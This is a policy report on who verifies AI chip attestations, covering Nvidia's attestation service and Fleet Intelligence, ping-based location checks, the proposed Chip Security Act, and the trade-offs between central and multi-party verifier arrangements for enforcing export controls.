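# Who checks the chips: central national verifier servers and multi-party verifier networks for AI chip attestation

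## What is chip attestation, and what does a verifier do?

In chip attestation, a processor proves facts about itself to someone far away by signing data with a secret key. In this report, "chips" means AI accelerators, such as the Nvidia data-center GPUs on which companies train and run large AI models. An attestation can show that a chip is genuine and identify the firmware it is running, which is the low-level software that controls the hardware. With timing measurements added, it can also show that the chip is within a certain distance of a known place.

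Nvidia built the feature for cloud customers, who want to know that a rented GPU is real and in a protected mode before they send it medical records or a valuable model. Governments have other uses in mind. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing the controls. Rival states might also use attestation to check compliance with an AI agreement. In each case, a party usually called the verifier must receive the signed data and judge it.

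### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia publishes few details of how its GPUs attest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for one model, the H100, from intercepted traffic between the GPU and its software.

Attestation starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key later, and only one security processor inside the GPU can use it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. Each time the GPU starts, it combines the fused key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and certifies that key with the first one. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of code or settings that changes if any part of them does.

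When a verifier wants to check the chip, the exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs the report with the attestation key. This is the evidence. On an H100 it holds 64 records, most of the substance being hashes of individual components, plus a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
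3. The verifier checks the signature and then the chain of certificates behind it. On the H100 five certificates lead from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The machine that hosts the GPU supplies part of that chain and could slip in a false root, so the verifier uses its own stored copy.
4. The verifier asks Nvidia's revocation service whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the certificates, as it might after a key leaked.
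5. The verifier fetches the reference values for those exact driver and firmware versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them, and compares them with the chip's measurements. One mismatch is enough to fail the chip.
6. The verifier issues an attestation result, its verdict. A verifier that serves other parties signs the result, so that they can rely on it without repeating the work.

The order of the steps varies a little. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system for running AI on protected hardware in which the verifier sends the nonce first, while Gu and colleagues saw the verifier check the certificates before it asked for the report. The order does not change the verdict. The nonce shows that the chip signed its reply after the verifier made its request, so a reply recorded before the chip was altered will not pass.

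A result can be a simple yes or no, but it usually includes more detail. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include whether the nonce matched, whether the signature was good, whether the certificates were valid, expired or revoked, and whether the measurements agreed with the reference values. A single true-or-false value gives the overall result. Other fields give the chip's unique identity and show whether its debugging facilities are on, which might matter to a cautious reader even when the overall value is "true".

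In the cloud, a GPU releases the keys for its protected session only once the attestation chain validates, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). If an export-control agency received a failed result, there would be no such automatic consequence, and the agency would have to decide what to do.

According to Nvidia, the evidence covers hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware at startup and while running, and the small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU. Nvidia's list does not include the driver itself, which runs on the host computer. A user asked on Nvidia's developer forum why the chip still passed with a modified driver loaded (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). The reply was that the attestation does not check the host's driver directly, so someone has to check it as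 part of the host's own attestation.

The evidence also doesn't include a location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Whoever controls the host can also block the exchange, and Gu and colleagues say the GPU's protections aren't designed to prevent such denial of service. A verifier used for enforcement therefore needs a rule for missing responses as well as for responses that fail its checks.

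### The roles and the two routes

Engineers have a common vocabulary for all this. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most of the internet's technical standards. Most people know the document as RFC 9334. It is informational rather than a formal standard, so it binds nobody, but its authors came from Microsoft, Intel and Huawei among other places, and it is the natural reference for anyone designing a system that has to work across companies and borders. It defines roles, which one organization may combine or several may share:

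- The *attester* is the device that produces evidence, here the chip.
- The *verifier* checks the evidence and produces the attestation result.
- The *relying party* acts on the result. It might be a cloud customer, a treaty body, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.
- The *endorser* vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence, typically by certifying its keys.
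- The *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that a genuine, unmodified device should report.

A manufacturer typically fills the last two roles. Its keys and hardware are the root of trust, meaning that all confidence in the chip's signatures depends on them.

The verifier's owner sets the rules for accepting evidence, and the relying party's owner sets separate rules for acting on the results, so two agencies could read the same result and reasonably do different things. Birkholz and colleagues also warn against treating an endorsement as permission. For example, a company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same factory. Similarly, under export controls, proving that a chip is a genuine H100 does not prove that it is the H100 the license was for. That also requires a register of which chip went to which buyer.

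Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the *passport model*, the chip sends its evidence to a verifier, gets a signed result back, and presents that result to whoever asks for it (the relying party), as a traveller shows a passport at several borders. Attestation fails if the verifier rejects the evidence, if the relying party finds the result insufficient, or if the verifier is unreachable. In the *background-check model*, the chip gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it without interpreting it to a verifier of its choice, as an employer calls an applicant's former employers. The same chip can use both routes for different audiences. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and Nvidia, note that Intel's verification service supports both.

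Birkholz and colleagues had banks, hospitals and power grids in mind, but states could use the same routes. With a passport, every state has to accept the same issuer, while with background checks, each state could send the evidence to its own verifier. Background checks also expose the evidence to more parties, which is a risk because knowing that a machine runs a weak version of its firmware helps an attacker choose a target.

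### Adding distance

Since the chip cannot be trusted to know where it is, proposals for checking location rely on timing. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the basic method. A landmark server, meaning a server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most about 100 km of distance:

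*D* ≤ 100 × *t*

where *D* is the distance in kilometres and *t* the round-trip time in milliseconds. A determined operator might beat fibre with a radio link, though nothing beats light in a vacuum, at about 300 km per millisecond. Using that speed turns the 100 into 150 and gives a limit that no equipment can get around.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A reply that takes 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km of Singapore if the signal travelled by fibre, and within 900 km however it travelled. Mainland China is much further away, so the chip is not there. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the fibre limit is 3,000 km, and the chip may be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection or in southern China.

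A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because congestion, indirect routes and the chip's own signing time all add delay, and an operator can add more on purpose. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. From limited trials with real connections, IAPS expected that chips near a landmark would often reply too slowly to pass under the stricter vacuum limit, perhaps more than half the time. Locations on either side of a border can also be hard to tell apart. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a server in Gdańsk would need a reply in under a millisecond, including signing time, to distinguish between them.

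The timing test works only if the chip signs its reply, because otherwise any computer near the landmark server could answer for a chip on another continent. A relay near the server does not have the chip's key, and forwarding the challenge to the real chip adds the delay that the test measures. The nonce must be unpredictable, because an operator who could guess it could have the chip sign it in advance and store the answer near the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the technique on H100s. The technique assumes that the landmark server does not misreport the times it measures.

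### Five jobs behind one word

RFC 9334 defines the verifier narrowly, as a single role, but a working system for checking chips involves at least five jobs, which different parties can do. This division is based on the RFC's roles and on how existing services operate, and is not an established scheme.

*Issuing challenges* means choosing nonces, deciding which chips to query and when, and running the landmark servers. *Vouching* means certifying and revoking the chips' keys and publishing reference values. *Judging* means comparing evidence with those values under some policy, which is what the RFC means by verification. *Keeping records* has no role of its own in the RFC and is easy to overlook, because whoever does the judging usually does it too. Nvidia, for instance, tells users of its verification service that it collects their IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs. Such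 records from every data center in a country would provide a fairly good map of the country's computing power. *Acting* on results is the relying party's job.

Each job gives its holder a different way to cheat, and this is what makes it worth asking who holds which:

| Job | What a dishonest holder could do | Central verifier | Multi-party verifier network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing challenges | Never query certain chips, or leak nonces in advance | The one authority | Each party, separately or jointly |
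| Vouching | Certify a fake chip, or approve altered firmware | Normally the manufacturer | Normally still the manufacturer |
| Judging | Pass a bad chip, or fail a good one | The one authority | Each party, on its own server |
| Keeping records | Delete, alter or leak them | The one authority | Each party, or all of them in shared custody |
| Acting | Ignore a failure, or punish without one | One government or company | Each state, or a treaty body |

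A *central verifier* is a verification service in which one authority issues the challenges, judges the evidence and keeps the records. The authority may be a vendor, a government or a third party that a government appoints. A service that runs on many servers in different countries is still a central verifier if one authority controls them all.

A *multi-party verifier network* consists of several verifiers run by parties that do not trust one another, each able to check the same chips. Each party's verifier is a *node*. If the network has to produce a common verdict, it needs a *quorum*, the number of nodes that must agree before the verdict counts. *Shared custody* of the records means that no party can read, alter, withhold or delete them alone. A network passes the useful test if a party can reach a verdict about a given chip without taking a rival's word for it. It can pass and still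 rely on a single manufacturer to vouch for the chips, as any near-term network almost certainly would.

Many arrangements fall in between, and some already exist. Intel (2026) runs a service that checks an Intel processor and the Nvidia GPUs attached to it together. Intel evaluates the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and copies Nvidia's verdict into its own signed result. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result. Intel's documentation accurately describes two independent verifiers, but only Nvidia evaluates the GPU. Intel also offers a local option in which it evaluates the GPU evidence itself, although the reference values and revocation status still come from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes another variant, in which customers with strict data rules keep copies of the reference values and revocation status on their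 own premises.

States could divide the jobs in other ways. One agency might judge all the evidence while several governments run the landmark servers, or each government might judge the evidence itself while an international body keeps the records. Nobody seems to have built either arrangement.

### Whom a verdict convinces

The signature on an attestation result proves who issued it, but not that the issuer ran the checks and reported what it found. In the RFC's scheme, a relying party expresses its trust in a verifier by storing the verifier's public key. Somebody decides beforehand to trust that verifier, for reasons outside the protocol.

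Birkholz and colleagues describe a way to strengthen the relying party's trust in the verifier. The verifier can also attest, proving which software it runs before the relying party accepts its results. This helps protect against malware and against an operator who secretly changes the code. But someone has to vouch for the verifier's hardware, and between rivals this is likely to be a company in one of their countries.

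Someone who doubts a verifier's result can ask for the raw evidence and recheck some of it. The chip's signature stays valid whoever examines it, and anyone can query Nvidia's reference values, according to the IETF's wiki. A second party could therefore confirm that a genuine chip once signed those measurements. It could not be sure when the chip signed them, because it did not choose the nonce and so cannot know that the nonce was fresh. It also could not recheck the length of the delay, because the landmark server observes the delay and the chip does not sign it, which leaves only the server's own statement as evidence.

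None of this is a great problem for a national agency. If BIS runs the server or picks the company that does, it has good reason to believe the results and can open an investigation based on them. But suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit the use of AI chips in some way, and the same server reported full compliance in every American data center. Even if the mathematics behind the signatures were flawless, Chinese officials would have no more reason to believe the report than to believe the American government itself. American officials would have the same problem with a server run by China.

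## Who receives and checks chip attestations today?

Nvidia receives and checks nearly all AI chip attestations today. It runs the service that checks evidence from its chips, supplies the reference values, and operates a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence that collects the results for whole data centers. No government appears to run a verifier for AI chips. A bill before Congress would give the US Commerce Department a role, mainly receiving reports.

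### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional maintenance service for spotting overheating, wasted power and failing parts. The company said at the time that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, free to anyone who owns, operates or rents Nvidia's data-center GPUs.

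The data is collected by an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each computer that hosts GPUs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can see what data it sends. The agent can read the machine's state but cannot change its settings. Most of what it sends is telemetry, such as power use, temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is. The telemetry goes to Nvidia's cloud, and the customer views it on a portal that Nvidia hosts, either for all its GPUs worldwide or by "compute zone", a group of machines that the customer has enrolled under one location.

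The agent also collects evidence by requesting measurements from the running GPU. The GPU signs them, and the agent sends them over a secure channel to the verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS compares the measurements with a manifest, a signed file of reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's startup firmware. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, the revocation service also covers the certificates used to sign manifests, so Nvidia can withdraw a manifest it has already published.

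NRAS then returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The check runs once a day, or whenever the customer requests it. The customer sees the result next to the GPU's entry in its inventory and can download a report covering the whole fleet.

Once the evidence leaves the customer's machine, Nvidia handles every step, including passing the verdict from one of its services to another. A daily check is frequent enough to reveal that a rack of chips has gone missing. It would be less effective against an operator who managed to load altered firmware after one check and restore the original before the next.

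Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, but it offers attestation only for the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, it offers only monitoring. Gu and colleagues showed that the H100 can attest, so the limitation is in the service, and Nvidia could presumably remove it.

The difference matters a lot to an auditor. An operator cannot forge a Blackwell chip's signature, but can falsify telemetry from a Hopper machine because the operator controls the computer that sends it. Publishing the agent's code reassures customers about their privacy but does little for the auditor, who can't tell whether the operator is running the published version or one modified to report whatever the operator likes.

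Fleet Intelligence can detect where the processors physically are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The signed evidence does not include location, so the software must get it some other way, and Nvidia did not explain the method at the launch or in May.

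BIS would need to know how a reported location was determined before deciding how much to trust it. If the customer supplies the location when enrolling the machine, a dishonest customer can enter a false one. If the location comes from the machine's internet address, the customer can route its traffic through another country. A timed and signed reply to a landmark server is much harder to fake.

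### Checking without sending evidence to Nvidia

Customers who don't want to send evidence to NRAS can use Nvidia's local verifier, which makes the same comparison on their own machine. The reference values still come from Nvidia.

The local verifier is less useful for convincing anyone else because its verdict comes from the customer, while the signature on an NRAS result at least ties the verdict to Nvidia. If BIS accepted a local verdict, it would be trusting the company it was auditing. BIS could instead run the comparison on its own computers, using evidence from exporters or data centers. That would make BIS a verifier, though it would still depend on Nvidia's keys and manifests. There is no sign that BIS has done this.

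### From optional to compulsory

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPU capacity) to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia now described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said that it already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's assessment that the announcement is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

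The figure of 100,000 is modest, since Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone. Nvidia hasn't said how many of the 100,000 are Hopper chips, so the number that attest through the tool could be much lower.

Nvidia did not give a start date or name the chip models covered. If the requirement extends to Hopper, for those chips it means sending telemetry. The company also did not say whether neoclouds must enroll chips they already own, or what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

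The least clear part is who will see the data. Stanciuc writes that the records feed BIS audits. Nvidia says customers verify their products "for BIS audits", which suggests that a customer would produce a report when BIS requested one. It is unclear whether BIS could also get data directly from Nvidia, or whether Nvidia would alert BIS unprompted if a thousand chips in Malaysia suddenly stopped reporting. Nvidia also did not mention the governments of the countries where the data centers are located, which may want to know what a foreign company is recording about them.

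The requirement would not cover every smuggling route. A front company that buys servers and ships them on may not be a neocloud, and would be unlikely to install the agent voluntarily. If a chip enrolled by a neocloud were smuggled, it would probably just stop reporting. To use that signal, someone needs a list of the chips each customer bought and has to follow up when one stops reporting. Nvidia says it will also keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment, which provides a check on the list itself.

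A correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, either. A company in China can rent GPUs in Singapore over the internet, and those GPUs would pass every test described so far. BIS issued separate rules on such remote access in November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rules may do more to spread Fleet Intelligence than Nvidia's own requirement. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get licenses.

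### The Senate hearing

Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee about chip smuggling. He told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips (Foundation for American Innovation, *The Chip Security Act*, 2025).

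In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the US government. The statement does not specify which information, or whether it includes attestation results.

In the opening remarks at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could hold such sensitive technology without permanent oversight. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer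 it thought was diverting them.

Nvidia earns money from the sales that its own verifier would help to police. This conflict of interest probably matters little when the verifier compares measurements, because outsiders can largely repeat that check. It matters more afterwards, when someone at Nvidia has to decide whether to treat a large customer's missing chips as a network fault or report them to BIS.

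### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version in May 2025, and the text has changed several times since. An August 2025 version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification on every covered product. Each product would need the mechanism before being exported or transferred within a foreign country. According to PolicyRisk, the covered export categories include those for advanced AI chips and for the computers that contain them.

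"Chip security mechanism" sounds like something inside a chip, but the definition is much wider. The copy of the bill in the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) includes software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. A 2025 draft substitute, also filed with the House Rules Committee, gives examples:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular certifications by a US-headquartered company that all the chips are accounted for, if the Secretary is satisfied that the company securely controls them;
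- "ping-based" verification, which uses the timing of network replies.

An exporter could satisfy a law written this way without attestation, by sending inspectors or signing a statement. Even if it chose pings, these provisions don't require it to send the evidence to the government.

License holders would have to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. The exporter would therefore be the first to judge whether a failed check was credible information or a glitch.

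The bill as introduced also gives the Secretary stronger, optional powers to verify the ownership and location of exported chips directly, keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and require license holders to supply the information for that record. The Commerce Department would hold a register of every controlled AI chip exported under the law if the Secretary used all of these powers, but only incident reports if the Secretary used none. The sponsors argue that better checks could make up for their cost by allowing larger and faster shipments to trusted partners.

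The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Details of the 2025 versions may not be in the new text. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $12 million through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

Supporters hope to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy law that Congress passes every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that act, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for their version, according to Newsroom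 America. On November 30 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said that the defense act should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China and other adversaries, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). His statement supports the general idea but doesn't commit him to this bill.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's report on the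 interview.

A cosponsor's memory of private conversations is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The Foundation for American Innovation, another supporter, says a small team of generalist engineers built the H100 demonstration in a few weeks. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use a tool it says verifies location.

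None of this shows that location checks would work well at scale against people trying to defeat them. The Foundation for American Innovation seems too optimistic in concluding that methods using a dozen or more landmark servers are nearly perfect at telling countries apart. It gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles for these methods, but a median doesn't describe the worst cases, and IAPS expected that many chips whose locations were reported truthfully would still reply too slowly to pass a strict test. With hundreds of thousands of chips, even a small rate of false alarms would create many cases to investigate.

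The trade associations want someone to validate the technology at global scale before Congress mandates it. The Action Fund reasonably calls this a Catch-22, because companies have little reason to deploy checks worldwide until they are required to. The associations' objection is also hard to reconcile with the broader definitions of the mechanism. Nvidia already inspects customers' sites, so a law that accepts inspections can't be technically infeasible. The objection is persuasive only if the Commerce Department requires pings for every chip.

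Foster plans to go further with a bill that would require operators to have a license to run advanced GPUs, with a check before each chip could connect. A failed check could then stop a chip from working, whereas today it produces a red mark on a dashboard.

### Who holds the five jobs

The table shows who does each of the five jobs as of December 2026, and who might do them under the Chip Security Act. These assignments are an interpretation of Nvidia's descriptions and the 2025 bill texts.

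| Job | Fleet Intelligence today | Under the Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing challenges | Nvidia's daily check, or the customer on demand, through an agent on the customer's machine | The exporter, by whatever method Commerce accepts; Commerce may also check directly |
| Vouching | Nvidia | Nvidia, for its own chips |
| Judging | Nvidia, through NRAS; the customer, if it uses the local verifier | The exporter first, then Commerce on the cases reported to it |
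| Keeping records | Nvidia's cloud; the customer can download reports | Exporters, plus a Commerce register if the Secretary chooses to keep one |
| Acting | BIS for export violations; Nvidia as the seller | BIS |

The entry for issuing challenges is the least certain. Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence does not mention who picks the nonce. If the agent on the customer's machine picks it, an operator who had modified the agent could have a chip sign many replies in advance, ship the chip to another country, and send in one reply a day.

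BIS can deny a license or open a case, but it currently learns of a missing chip only if Nvidia or the customer reports it, or if its own auditors happen to check.

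## Why do current proposals favour one central verifier?

Current proposals favour one central verifier because their purpose is to enforce export controls. One government writes those rules, grants the licences and prosecutes smugglers, so only that government needs to know where the chips are. A single verifier under its authority is the simplest way to collect that information.

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, gives an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is over four times the number of GPUs Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers today. BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. These methods catch some smugglers, but Feldgoise says the system is struggling.

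### Pings first, then inspectors

*Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET's Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, makes the most developed case for a central system. It compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory-management tools and several kinds of geolocation on whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and the ping-based check, in which landmark servers time a chip's signed replies, meet all four criteria.

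Pings are by far the least precise geolocation method. IAPS gives their precision as 10 to 1,000 kilometres, compared with roughly 3 to 100 metres for satellite positioning and 50 to 500 metres for methods that use nearby cell towers or wifi routers. But according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a smuggler can fake a GPS signal for about $200, and satellite signals often can't get through data center walls. Faking a fast signed reply is much harder. Export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in, so it makes sense to give up some precision for security.

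In CSET's design, routine pings monitor the chips and inspectors follow up on leads. BIS can't tell from a missing reply whether someone has stolen a chip, resold it or unplugged it for repair, but an inspector at the data center can often find out.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result is useful but less certain than the number of scenarios suggests, because each scenario rests on assumptions and nobody knows the true scale of smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that smuggling is like an iceberg, and that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of it is under water. The simulations also compare only pings and inspections, so they give no reason to prefer one operator to several.

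CSET would phase in its full design, first letting companies choose their own methods as long as these met the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could make one or more methods compulsory. The Chip Security Act is looser, since the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 still leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). One option that Newsroom America lists, a company's own statement about its chips, would probably fail CSET's verifiability test.

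BIS may soon have to choose who runs the verifier servers. On December 3, 2026, Senator Scott signaled support for a slate of chip bills that committee members want in the year-end defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) complains that using the defense act is inhibiting debate about the proposal. There has been very little debate about who should run the servers.

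### One list of chips

The best argument for centralization is that chips change hands. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. If each company had to report only on the chips it held, a distributor in Singapore could truthfully report delivering 1,000 chips to a reseller, and the reseller could truthfully report selling them to a data center in Malaysia. Nobody would have to check whether the chips were still there a year later.

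CSET would therefore make a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. This entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

The verifier needs a list of where each chip should be as much as it needs the timing checks. A reply that places a chip within 600 km of Singapore is reassuring if the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, but is a reason to investigate if it should be in Tokyo. IAPS had already suggested combining timing checks with a central registry, which might hold each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place or country of deployment. Mobile networks use a similar system. A phone sends its unique number when it connects, and the network rejects it if the number is on a central list of stolen phones.

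Such a list would soon be out of date if owners didn't report resales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and transfers of ownership. Smugglers wouldn't send notice, but their chips would stop responding from the registered location, and the last owner on the list would have to explain why.

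All this supports having one list more strongly than it supports having one verifier, because several verifiers could consult the same list and run their own checks. Secrecy is a better reason for BIS to do the verification alone. The smuggled chips are going to China, so if a Chinese node had access to the list and the results, Chinese officials would learn which shipments BIS had noticed, and BIS could hardly rely on them to keep that secret.

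### Costs and blind spots

IAPS expected a software-only timing system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", which seems more realistic for a system that BIS would use for enforcement. Over three years, $1 million would pay for one or two engineers and some rented servers, but not for investigating the chips that failed the check.

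CSET is also cautious about the benefits. It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide for policymakers, points out that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. If smugglers divert a crate on its way to the buyer, the chips inside have not yet replied to any checks, so BIS would notice they were missing only if the list showed when to expect them.

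A well-funded operator could also lease dark fibre, meaning spare cable with no other traffic on it. IAPS warns that a distant chip could then reply faster than expected. The chip could seem closer than it is if the system estimated distance from typical internet delays, but a limit based on the speed of light would still hold.

Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its secret key and have a computer near the landmark server answer in the chip's place, as Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose identifying each GPU by the quirks of its hardware instead. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

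A network of verifiers would have the same blind spots if it used the same timing checks, so these blind spots count more against pings in general than against a central operator.

### Vendor, government or certified third party

Avellar says the operator could be BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. To avoid conflicts of interest in a ping-based system, CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to run the landmark servers and the reporting servers, which presumably collect the results.

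The table compares the three operators. Some entries follow from these proposals, but most are inferences from each operator's powers and incentives.

| | Vendor | BIS | Certified third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | High: it earns money from the buyers it checks | Lower, though trade policy may affect which cases it pursues | Low, if exporters neither choose it nor pay it directly |
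| Legal compulsion | Contracts, and refusing future sales | License conditions and penalties | Whatever BIS requires of exporters on its behalf |
| Speed of enforcement | Quick to detect, perhaps slow to report | Can open a case at once, if it has the staff | Quick to detect, then has to pass the case to BIS |
| Secrecy towards smugglers | Weak if customers can see their results | Strong | Fairly strong, depending on its staff and contracts |
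| Cost | Lowest at first, since Nvidia already has a service | Public money, and engineers BIS would have to hire | A new organization, probably funded by fees |
| Accountability | To shareholders, and to BIS for breaches of export law | To Congress and the courts | To BIS, which can withdraw certification |

The vendor's great advantage is that it has already built much of the system. Some supporters of the Chip Security Act also say company control protects buyers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund contrasts the bill with the Clipper Chip, a classified 1990s US government project for encryption chips that would let officials read private communications. The Fund says that under the bill, companies would run the whole process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

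This arrangement would give buyers some privacy, but confirmation could be slow. If 500 chips stopped reporting, the company might have to arrange a site visit, and the chips could be running in another country by the time it was sure.

In November 2026 NVIDIA announced a new chief compliance officer who would report to the chief executive and the board. That should give compliance more weight inside the company, though the officer will still work for the firm that sells the chips.

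Another weakness of the vendor's current service, Fleet Intelligence, is that it shows customers their own results, so a front company could see which of its chips had started failing checks. A government operator could keep the results secret and vary the timing of its checks. Rehman makes a related criticism of the bill, which refers to "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Anyone who knows the date of an inspection can move things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address it in its rules.

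Of the three, BIS has the strongest legal powers but the fewest spare resources. Avellar says that its budget is relatively small, that its technology is outdated, and that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully cover the shortfall. If BIS ran the servers with its current staff, it might receive alarms promptly but not read them for weeks.

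A third party could hire the necessary engineers and would have no chips to sell, but no such organization exists yet, and neither does a system for accrediting one. If each exporter chose and paid its own auditor, strict auditors would lose business to lenient ones. BIS could avoid this by appointing the operator itself and charging every exporter the same fee per chip.

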